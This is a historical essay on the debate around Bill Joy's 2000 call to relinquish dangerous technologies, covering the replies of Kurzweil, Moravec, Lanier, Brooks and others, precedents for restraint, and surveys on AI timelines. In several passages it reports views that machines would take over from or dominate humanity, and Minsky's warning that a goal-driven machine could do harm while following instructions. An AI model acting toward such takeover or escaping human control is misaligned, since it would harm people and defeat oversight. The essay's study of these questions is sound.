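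According to Scheinin, Joy suggested in 2001 that scientists should perhaps stop manipulating genes, even if gene therapy might save a child from incurable cancer. If the consequences for society were dire, he said, "No, we don't have to fix it." He added that people had left the room when he said this before.

Two of the panelists who responded to Joy were unconvinced. Ken Culver, a geneticist at the drug company Novartis, asked whether people really wanted to give up understanding the human genome because of a speculative theory. Manuela Veloso, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, pointed out that her robots depended on the fast computers Joy had helped to build, and told him she would close her laboratory if he shut down Sun Microsystems.

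This disagreement depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk of human extinction. About 50 million people died in 2000. If new technologies could have prevented every death, delaying them by ten years would have allowed roughly 500 million deaths, or 8 percent of the six billion people then alive. A delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than eight percentage points would have prevented more deaths than it allowed, even without counting future generations. No real technology prevents every death, so a smaller reduction would be enough. More's objection is therefore strong if the danger is tiny or if waiting would not reduce it. Someone who accepts the extinction estimates Joy cited, and thinks relinquishment would work, can reasonably reject it.

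### Competition and the spread of knowledge

Moravec thought competition would defeat any attempt to stop the research. In his Stanford talk, transcribed by organism.earth, he recalled a saying from the late 1980s, when American companies were losing to Japanese ones: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." A company that gives up a useful technology may therefore not survive. He told Chaudhry that people would turn into robots and that this was "both inevitable and desirable". Joy replied that people did not have to subject their moral choices to Darwinism.

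Rules that bind every competitor can remove this disadvantage. In 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, and they later banned almost all production. When factories in eastern China secretly made more of one CFC after 2012, scientists noticed it in air samples, and emissions soon fell again. But CFCs were easier to control than software would be, because chemical companies had substitutes to sell and instruments can detect CFCs from hundreds of miles away, while inspectors have no comparable way to detect a secret computer program.

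Jim Gray, a computer scientist at Microsoft, wrote to Wired that the problem might have no solution. He regarded knowledge and technology as independent entities that would spread regardless of what people did. Joy partly agreed. He had written that ideas are easy to copy and cannot be taken back, and for that reason he wanted to stop dangerous research before it led to a discovery.

Knowledge doesn't always spread by itself, though. Around 2000, American engineers needed more Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads. Production had stopped in 1989, few of the staff and records remained, and the engineers spent years relearning how to make it. Gray's claim fits software and gene sequences, which anyone can copy exactly, better than it fits manufacturing skills.

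Jim Clark, who founded Silicon Graphics and Netscape, doubted that any group of scientists could be large enough to halt harmful research. He also thought it better for enlightened people to discover dangerous things before someone with bad intentions did.

The early history of nuclear research offers evidence on both sides. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb, but a team in Paris published anyway. The next year Enrico Fermi, at Szilard's urging, withheld his finding that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. This hindered German physicists, who had tested impure graphite and gave up on it. But the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and in 1942 he warned Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

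Michael Dertouzos, the MIT laboratory director, raised the problem of choosing what to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him arguing that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad on balance, so they cannot judge technologies that do not exist yet. But Joy needed to know only whether a technology could cause a disaster from which nobody would recover, and people can often recognize that possibility without predicting everything else the technology will do.

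### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil did not reject relinquishment altogether. He wrote that he and Joy disagreed, if at all, about its "granularity", meaning how broad the forbidden areas should be. Kaczynski would have given up all modern technology, and Kurzweil thought Joy wanted to give up whole fields. Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out only specific, especially dangerous things. Kurzweil gave two examples:

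- Under a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, nanotechnologists would not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment.
- No self-copying machine would carry its own instructions for copying. In Merkle's "broadcast architecture", the machines would get these instructions from a secure central server, so the operators could stop the copying by switching it off.

Engineers cannot use the broadcast architecture with ordinary bacteria, because each cell carries its own DNA. Kurzweil thought nanotechnology could be safer than biotechnology in this respect.

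Kurzweil thought narrow limits would not be enough but would give people more time to develop defenses. He also wanted regulators and computer-assisted police surveillance, and mentioned that intelligence agencies already used software to spot particular words in telephone calls. Gilmore's worry about a police state therefore applies to Kurzweil's plan, though less strongly. The safeguards would mostly prevent accidents, and Kurzweil acknowledged in *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* that a determined attacker could generally get around them.

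Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and computer scientist, liked the idea of granularity but warned in Wired: "Categories of relinquishment that require nonrelinquished enforcement are probably bad." If governments banned tiny self-copying machines but could find illegal ones only by using similar machines, the police would have a monopoly on the technology and would have to improve it.

Kurzweil had moved a little closer to Joy by the end of the Stanford symposium. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil made fun of Joy with an invented press release in which Joy announced that he would stop developing software and hardware because they might harm the world. Within half an hour, according to the attendee who reported for the Ceptual Institute, Kurzweil conceded that pursuing absolutely all research without restraint was probably naive. The attendee was paraphrasing, so Kurzweil may not have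 used the word "naive".

Scientists had reconstructed the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918, and its genome was public. In October 2005, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) jointly objected to the publication in *A recipe for destruction*, a *New York Times* opinion article. In the passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, they called for international agreements by scientific organizations to limit such publications, and for a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against viruses.

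The political scientist Rubin (2009) used Kurzweil and Joy's article to show that the usual case against restraint "proves too much". If the existence of a market or the freedom of research were enough to rule out restraint, Kurzweil would have had no grounds for objecting to the publication. Rubin argued that scientists can be free to do research without distributing all their results as widely as possible. Limiting distribution hinders science less than giving up the research, as Joy proposed, but it also protects people less, because a single leak can undo it.

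### Brakes that already existed

Larry Smarr, a computer scientist at the University of California at San Diego, wanted a meeting like the one at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met there to decide how to handle experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Some biologists had paused the riskiest of these experiments the year before. At Asilomar they matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each type and agreed to put off the most dangerous ones.

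Smarr thought a real disaster had been very unlikely and the cost of containment very high. But the biologists had won the public's confidence by showing restraint, and their field had flourished. Freeman Dyson also praised them, saying they had behaved far more responsibly than physicists had thirty years earlier.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause dangerous research for a while. That pause was easier than what Joy wanted because it was short, few laboratories could do the experiments, and companies had not yet invested much in them. Kurzweil said that the guidelines had worked well for more than 25 years but that a bioterrorist would not have to follow them.

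At Stanford, Holland recommended permanent bodies to regulate dangerous technologies and promote discussion of them. He compared the dangers to those of the Manhattan Project. Kevin Kelly proposed in Wired that every new technology should come with a report on its intended effects, so that people could check the predictions five years or a generation later and learn which methods of forecasting worked. These checks would be useful for ordinary technologies, but they would come too late if a technology killed everyone.

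Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, thought plenty of things already slowed technology down. Brown and Duguid made this argument in more detail. They accused Joy of tunnel vision for ignoring the governments, courts, markets and social movements that redirect technology. They cited nuclear power, genetically modified crops and two famous warnings. Thomas Malthus had predicted two centuries earlier that population would outgrow the food supply, and H. G. Wells had predicted a century after Malthus that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid thought both warnings had prevented the outcomes they described, and they valued Joy's essay for the same reason.

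Some of their examples are better than others. Monsanto never sold its sterile seeds, so public pressure did stop that product. But farmers planted genetically modified crops on about 40 million hectares in 1999 and about 190 million in 2019, so boycotts mainly affected Europe. Malthus was wrong largely because harvests grew and birth rates later fell, and his warning probably caused neither change. Much of the opposition to nuclear power came after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which people could learn from because the damage was limited.

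The computer industry saw little need for further restraints on research. "There has not been a broad outpouring of concern within the industry," Joy told Chaudhry in the week after the symposium. He also complained that scientists were fatalistic about technology. In early 2001 he told Scheinin about a rabbi who had suggested declaring nanotechnology not kosher and having the pope call it a mortal sin. Joy found this interesting, but said that most people in his company did not think like that.

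### Later attempts at restraint

Biologists have since tried several limits of the narrow kind that Kurzweil recommended. In January 2012, influenza researchers paused experiments on making bird flu spread more easily between mammals and resumed them a year later. The United States government withheld funding from some similar experiments between 2014 and 2017.

In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should build mirror bacteria without convincing evidence that they would be safe. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life builds its proteins and DNA from the same forms. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. Immune systems might not recognize it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, so it might spread unchecked among people, animals and plants.

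The scientists thought that building a mirror bacterium would take at least another decade, and some had themselves been working toward mirror cells. They did not object to mirror-image molecules that cannot reproduce, which may be useful as drugs. Like the Foresight guideline, their proposal rules out something that copies itself but lets the rest of the field continue. Clark's objection is also weaker here, because so few laboratories have the necessary skills that a small group can make a difference. But mirror bacteria are much easier to give up than AI because nobody earns money from them.

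John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in his 2010 essay "Accelerating AI" that governments could not verify a ban on AI. Inspectors have trouble even with nuclear weapons, which require large facilities and rare materials, while programmers can work almost anywhere. The advantage from cheating would also be so large that countries could not trust one another to comply. He wanted governments to support research into AI that would be friendly to people.

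AI has become easier to monitor since 2000, because training a leading model now takes a huge number of specialized chips that very few manufacturers can make. This may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every 16 months, as it once did in image recognition, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 7,400 in five years and about 550 in ten. Inspectors would then have to track smaller and smaller groups of chips.

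In March 2023, an open letter called on laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including prominent AI researchers, but none of the leading companies paused. A statement in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky had cofounded, published a draft treaty that would cap the training of any model at 10^24 operations, about three times the number used to train GPT-3.

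By early December 2026, no major government had adopted a pause or a cap of this kind. Members of the US Congress were discussing a draft bill, the SAFE AI Act, that would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in *Transformer*, most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

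## Which computer scientists took replacement seriously and which dismissed it

Neither John Seely Brown nor Hans Moravec shared Joy's alarm. Brown thought intelligent machines were still very far off, while Moravec thought they were only decades away and looked forward to them. "Taking replacement seriously" can therefore mean expecting machines to match human intelligence by 2100 or thinking that such machines would endanger humanity, and some people did only one of these.

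The table shows where the main participants stood in 2000 and 2001. "Unknown" means that the surviving accounts record no answer.

| Person | Would machines match people by 2100? | Would that endanger humanity? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy | Yes, perhaps by 2030 | Yes | Joy accepted the hardware forecasts and proposed relinquishment |
| Hans Moravec | Yes, by about 2040 | People would lose their place, which he welcomed | He called the machines humanity's "mind children" |
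| Ray Kurzweil | Yes, by about 2030 | Yes, but people could manage the danger | He gave humanity a "better than even chance" |
| Douglas Hofstadter | Undecided | Possibly | He organized two symposia on the question and described a "High IQ" route to destruction |
| John Holland | No | Unknown | He thought the theory of intelligence was too weak; his warning about unrecoverable mistakes covered technology in general |
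| John Koza | Not soon | Unknown | He stressed how much computing a mind would need |
| Ralph Merkle | Unknown | Unknown | He spoke about nanotechnology and opposed relinquishment |
| Kevin Kelly | In many separate abilities | Probably not | He expected machines to fill new niches |
| Jaron Lanier | Doubtful | Not from the machines themselves | He thought software was too brittle |
| Michael Dertouzos | Nobody could know | Nobody could judge in advance | He called a prediction either way a belief |
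| John Seely Brown | Far off, with no date | Society would probably steer the technology | He and Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision |

Moravec agreed with Joy that machines would take over from people and disagreed only about whether this was bad. In the talk transcribed by organism.earth, he also disputed Joy's claim to hold a minority view. He said many people were apprehensive about the future, and he thought the main reason was fear of change, since they knew how to live as they were but did not know what they would become.

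Linksvayer believed he had heard Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 percent. Joy probably got this range by combining the Leslie and Kurzweil estimates cited in his essay, in which case it was not an independent guess.

Kurzweil thought people could defend themselves against the misuse of technology partly by sharing information. He suggested that communication over the Internet could act as an immune system, according to Craig Kaplan's notes, published by the Ceptual Institute.

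Koza may have been closer to Joy than the table suggests. Linksvayer heard him support Joy on giving up dangerous technologies, but no other account of the symposium mentions this, and those technologies may not have included intelligent machines. The table omits Frank Drake because he talked about radio telescopes.

Lanier feared what rich people would do with technology. He wrote that the richest might make their children more intelligent and become nearly immortal, until they and everyone else were practically different species. He expected bad software to keep immortality expensive, so only a few could buy it. Better software would make it cheap, but would also make the biological weapons Joy feared cheap. He therefore thought that the faults of computers were humanity's best protection, even though they could also help create a ruling class of near-immortals.

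He did not think tiny robots would take over. He thought they would run old software, evolve as slowly as bacteria, or do new things but depend on people. In all three cases, humans would be in control, "for better or for worse". He therefore held individual people responsible for whatever happened, and thought that treating technology as if it acted on its own gave them an excuse.

Kelly accepted that machines would surpass people in particular skills. He told the audience that a calculator was already better at arithmetic than anyone in the room, yet nobody envied it or felt threatened. In his text on The Technium, he also wrote that a technology nobody could worry about was not revolutionary enough. He expected people to build robots mostly for work they did not want to do, which would leave them free to do anything else. Moravec described a similar life of comfortable retirement but did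 not expect it to last.

### The replies to Joy

*Wired* gave about ten pages of its July 2000 issue to letters from 85 readers. *Responses to Joy in Wired* (2000), a post to a mailing list of technology enthusiasts, reports that most were favorable. Its author was disappointed, having expected readers to criticize Joy's essay harshly. The computer-book publisher Tim O'Reilly wished political leaders would be as moved by the essay as Edmund Burke had been by the painter Joshua Reynolds's farewell speech. Bruce Sterling, a science fiction writer, approved of an "ubergeek" stepping forward with a moral crisis and a personal confession.

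The essay also drew answers from Scott McNealy, chief executive of Sun, where Joy worked; Eric Schmidt, who ran the software company Novell and later headed Google; and Ed Lazowska, who chaired the computer science department at the University of Washington. They evidently thought the essay important enough to answer, but that doesn't mean they believed its warning.

Richard Wallace, who had built the chat program Alice, worried that the essay's talk of dangerous robots would make it harder to get money for research in his field. He had an obvious interest, but the worry was reasonable, because many robotics and AI projects depended on grants and could lose them long before anyone built a dangerous machine.

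Sid Karin, who directed a national partnership of American supercomputing centers, praised Joy for starting the discussion but rejected most of what he had said. Karin did not believe that technologists were bound to create monsters, whether dangerous foods, destructive self-replicators or hostile robots. He asked why Joy had named only three technologies when computing already raised hard questions. Vets were putting identification chips in pets, and researchers were tracking wild animals by satellite. Karin asked whether parents should do the same to small children, and whether anyone should be able to locate everyone all the time.

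Karin thought scientists should speak publicly about the benefits of their work as well as its dangers. He wondered whether fear was keeping people from making good use of nuclear power. He wrote that "we will deserve what we get" if scientists leave such questions to politicians, professional ethicists and patent attorneys.

His reply shows that a reader could praise Joy for raising the subject while disagreeing with almost everything he said about it, so the favorable letters are weak evidence that people accepted Joy's forecast. In the week after the Stanford symposium, Chaudhry had found Silicon Valley largely unimpressed.

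### What AI researchers said

On 19 October 2000, Carnegie Mellon University held a conference on whether computers would help or hinder building a good world by 2050. Kurzweil, Moravec and Joy took part, Joy through a recorded interview that let viewers type questions. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) described the panel as mostly "true believers" who argued mainly about whether intelligent machines would obey people or destroy them, and reported that nobody considered that such machines might not arrive.

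Raj Reddy, the roboticist who founded Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute, opened his talk by predicting that Bill Joy, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec would all be wrong. He did not think society would spend billions of dollars to create robots that exceeded human abilities. He expected cheap storage to change life more than such robots would. For less than the price of a pizza, a few petabytes (quadrillions of bytes) would hold a record of everything a person said and did, and that person's descendants could ask it questions.

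Reddy was wrong about funding, as companies have since invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and several openly aim to exceed human abilities. They could invest step by step because each improved system had paying customers, much as Moravec had expected for robots.

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research and winner of the Nobel Prize in economics, was calmer than either side. He said people's task was to make the future, not to predict it, and that the villain was more often a human being than a computer. He expected robots to beat people at soccer one day but did not think this should upset anyone, since people had gone on playing chess after Deep Blue. Simon had good reason to be careful about dates, because in 1965 he had predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

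David Gelernter, the Yale computer scientist whom Kaczynski had injured, doubted that a mind was like software, because a program can move from one computer to another but a person's mind cannot run on someone else's brain. He thought a computer would have to reproduce emotion, dreams and physical sensation before it could think, and told the audience that it would first have to learn to hallucinate. He did not mean making up facts, which is what engineers now call hallucination in language models.

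Rodney Brooks directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and had built insect-like robots that walked without a central plan. Edge (2000), a website where scientists discuss one another's essays, lists him twice among the people who commented on Lanier's manifesto. In January 2001 Brooks discussed in *Nature* why robots and simulations of living things still seemed so much less alive than real animals. He offered four possible explanations:

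- Researchers had set a few parameters wrongly.
- Their models were too simple.
- They lacked computing power.
- They were missing something fundamental about living things that nobody had yet imagined.

Brooks favored the last of these. He probably meant a new way of describing how living matter is organized, and he did not mean a soul or a special substance. If he was right, faster computers would not be enough. His view of how difficult the problem was came close to Holland's, but he had no doubt that machines could have minds, because he thought people were machines.

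In his 2002 book *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks rejected the idea that robots would take over, because he expected people to put more and more technology into their own bodies and so keep up with anything they built. Kurzweil also predicted that people would merge with machines, but Brooks did not share his timetable and suspected that hopes of immortality had influenced both Kurzweil and Moravec. Brooks's argument holds only if implants improve as quickly as separate machines do. They have improved more slowly, because surgeons have to test each implant in living people, while a company can replace a computer program overnight.

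Marvin Minsky, who cofounded the MIT laboratory, had answered almost exactly Hofstadter's question in *Scientific American* in 1994. He wrote that robots would inherit the earth, "but they will be our children." Still, he was scornful about the state of the field. In a 2001 talk called "It's 2001. Where Is HAL?", he complained that no program could tell a dog from a cat or answer questions that a four-year-old could. He blamed researchers for neglecting common sense in favor of fashionable methods, including genetic algorithms and neural networks, which could reliably tell dogs from cats about a decade later.

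Minsky expected machine successors and broadly welcomed them, but he also saw a danger that most of the debaters missed. In a 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's story *True Names*, he warned that it is always risky to give a powerful servant a goal without understanding how the servant will achieve it. A machine could do terrible harm while carrying out its instructions.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and commented on a Moravec essay for Edge in July 2000, was more cautious about dates. In an introduction to AI on his Stanford web page, he wrote that most researchers thought fundamental new ideas were needed, so nobody could predict when machines would reach human level. He himself thought computers had been fast enough thirty years earlier, but nobody had known how to program them.

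A few people who built intelligent machines were as alarmed as Joy, or more so. Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would probably dominate people by about 2050. Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains out of reprogrammable chips, predicted that a war over whether to create godlike machines would kill billions of people. Neither man was typical, and many colleagues regarded both as publicity seekers.

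AI researchers were divided over replacement. Kurzweil, Moravec and Reddy had all built systems that recognized patterns or moved through rooms, but Reddy thought the others' predictions were wrong. Most of the AI researchers agreed that machines could in principle think. They disagreed about how many discoveries were still needed, which nobody had a way to count.

### What the record can show

These statements cannot show what proportion of computer scientists took replacement seriously, because none of the groups was a representative sample. Hofstadter left out people who thought intelligence required a biological brain. *Wired*'s editors chose which letters to print, and people who found the essay ridiculous may not have bothered to write. Carnegie Mellon had promoted AI for decades and invited several people known for bold predictions.

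Joy's fame made the alarm about robots replacing humanity look better supported than it was. He was an expert on operating systems, programming languages and processors, but he had not worked on AI. He could judge whether computers would keep getting faster, but he relied on Kurzweil and Moravec for what would follow, so his agreement adds little evidence that their forecasts were right.

Lanier wrote that arguments among his colleagues over whether a computer could ever be conscious had begun to die down in the previous five years, because most of them now assumed that it could. He called his own position "unpopular and even resented". He said many of his friends and colleagues believed in some version of the coming upheaval, and that technologists talked about it more than natural scientists did. But his acquaintances included many people in Silicon Valley who were unusually interested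 in such ideas.

His report is consistent with McCarthy's. Most AI researchers probably thought that intelligent machines were possible and that nobody could say when they would arrive. A listener could easily mistake the first belief for agreement with Kurzweil, or the second for agreement with Searle.

There appears to be no survey of AI researchers from around 2000 to show how many held each view. In 1973, the British AI researcher Donald Michie reported a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field. Almost all expected machines to need more than 20 years to reach the level of an adult human. When asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs, about half called it negligible, most of the rest called it substantial, and a few called it overwhelming. Concern about replacement was therefore already common among specialists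 more than 25 years before the 2000 debate.

In 2005 the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge carried out what seems to be the first survey after the debate with usable numbers. He asked 26 contributors to meetings on nanotechnology, biology, computing and cognitive science when people would have the knowledge and computing power to build the equivalent of a human brain. Few of the 26 worked on AI. The median answer was 2085, which is within Hofstadter's deadline but more than half a century after Kurzweil's date.

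In 2006, the organizers of a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research asked participants when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41 percent said it would never happen. Fewer than one in five expected it by 2056. Some of those who said "more than 50 years" may have expected it by 2100, so we can't tell from the answers how many would have said yes to the question at Stanford. The word "every" may also have made participants more doubtful, since a machine could take over most human work without simulating emotions such as grief.

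A panel convened by the main American association of AI researchers reported in 2009 that its members were generally skeptical of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. Opinion then moved toward Kurzweil's view. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups with an interest in AI, and the median respondent gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machines by 2040. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers. In their combined forecast, machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, compared with 2060 in the forecast from a year earlier. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

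These surveys don't prove what researchers thought in 2000, and people who worry about AI may be more willing to answer them. But the results from 2005 and 2006 suggest that Kurzweil and Moravec gave much earlier dates than most specialists would have. By 2023, the combined forecast was only seven years later than Moravec's date of 2040.

### What the participants came to believe

Hofstadter has changed his mind the most. His paper on Moore's law and the fate of humanity appeared in 2005 in a book honoring Holland. In 2007, he told *American Scientist* that Kurzweil's and Moravec's books mixed good ideas with rubbish so thoroughly that it was hard to separate them. In a 2008 interview, he supposed that machines would eventually surpass people, but said he would not want to be alive to see it.

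David Cope's music program had already frightened Douglas Hofstadter in the 1990s. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former student of Hofstadter's, describes this in her 2019 book on AI. He feared that creativity and emotion might turn out to be easy to mechanize, because this would make the human minds he most admired seem shallow. The mistakes of later programs reassured him somewhat. In June 2022 he published examples in *The Economist* of GPT-3 giving absurd answers to absurd questions, which he took as a sign that it had no idea what it was talking about.

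A year later, in a 2023 interview, he told the game designer Amy Jo Kim that he had not expected such progress for a very long time and now thought about it practically every day. He feared that machines would soon leave humanity behind and become as incomprehensible to people "as we are to cockroaches". He had also taken the danger seriously in 2000, and his opinion of what intelligent machines would mean had changed far less since then than his estimate of when they would arrive.

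Kurzweil's views have changed little. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he still expected AI to reach human level by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045, and he repeated the 2029 forecast in a lecture at MIT in October 2025. In 2023, he rejected the proposed six-month pause in AI training, saying that its terms were too vague and that anyone who agreed to it might fall behind those who did not. He had made much the same objection to Joy's relinquishment.

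Joy turned to investing and new kinds of batteries. When Reiss interviewed him after he left Sun in 2003, he was still worried about a technological disaster but also wanted to build useful things. He appears to have published nothing about the AI of the 2020s comparable to his *Wired* essay, so it is unclear whether he would now change his forecast or his remedy.

Lanier still does not regard computers as beings. In a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "There Is No A.I.", he argued that a language model is a way of combining the work of the many people who wrote its training data, and that those people should receive credit and payment. He takes the danger seriously, but has said that technology is more likely to drive people insane than to destroy them. Moravec had wanted humans to have a long and comfortable retirement, but in 2025 Lanier told Vox about a lunch with young AI scientists who thought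 it wrong to have human babies, because parents would become more committed to a child than to the AI of the future.

Kelly has moved closer to the idea of replacement but remains cheerful about it. In 2017 he called the fear of a superhuman AI a myth and repeated that there are many kinds of intelligence, with no single scale on which machines could overtake people. But in a 2025 essay, "The Handoff to Bots", he observed that the world's population will probably begin to shrink within decades. He suggested that machines could take over much of the work, and even some of the consumption, that keeps the economy growing. Machines would not have to push people out, because there would be fewer people to fill those roles. But if machines became consumers, companies would have less reason to care what people wanted, which was one of the worries behind Moravec's argument about competition.

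Brooks remains the best-known skeptic among the AI researchers of 2000. In his essay "Mistaking Performance for Competence", included in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, he argued that people who see a machine do one thing well wrongly assume it can do everything a person with the same skill could do. In September 2025, he wrote that humanoid robots would not become dexterous by watching videos of people, because videos leave out touch.

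In January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about AI, robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. He predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and that he would not live to see a robot that understood people as well as a six-year-old does. His annual reports now also cover language models, but according to New Savanna's *How come no one mentions Rodney Brooks in the LLM debates?* (2026), people arguing about those models ignore the reports.
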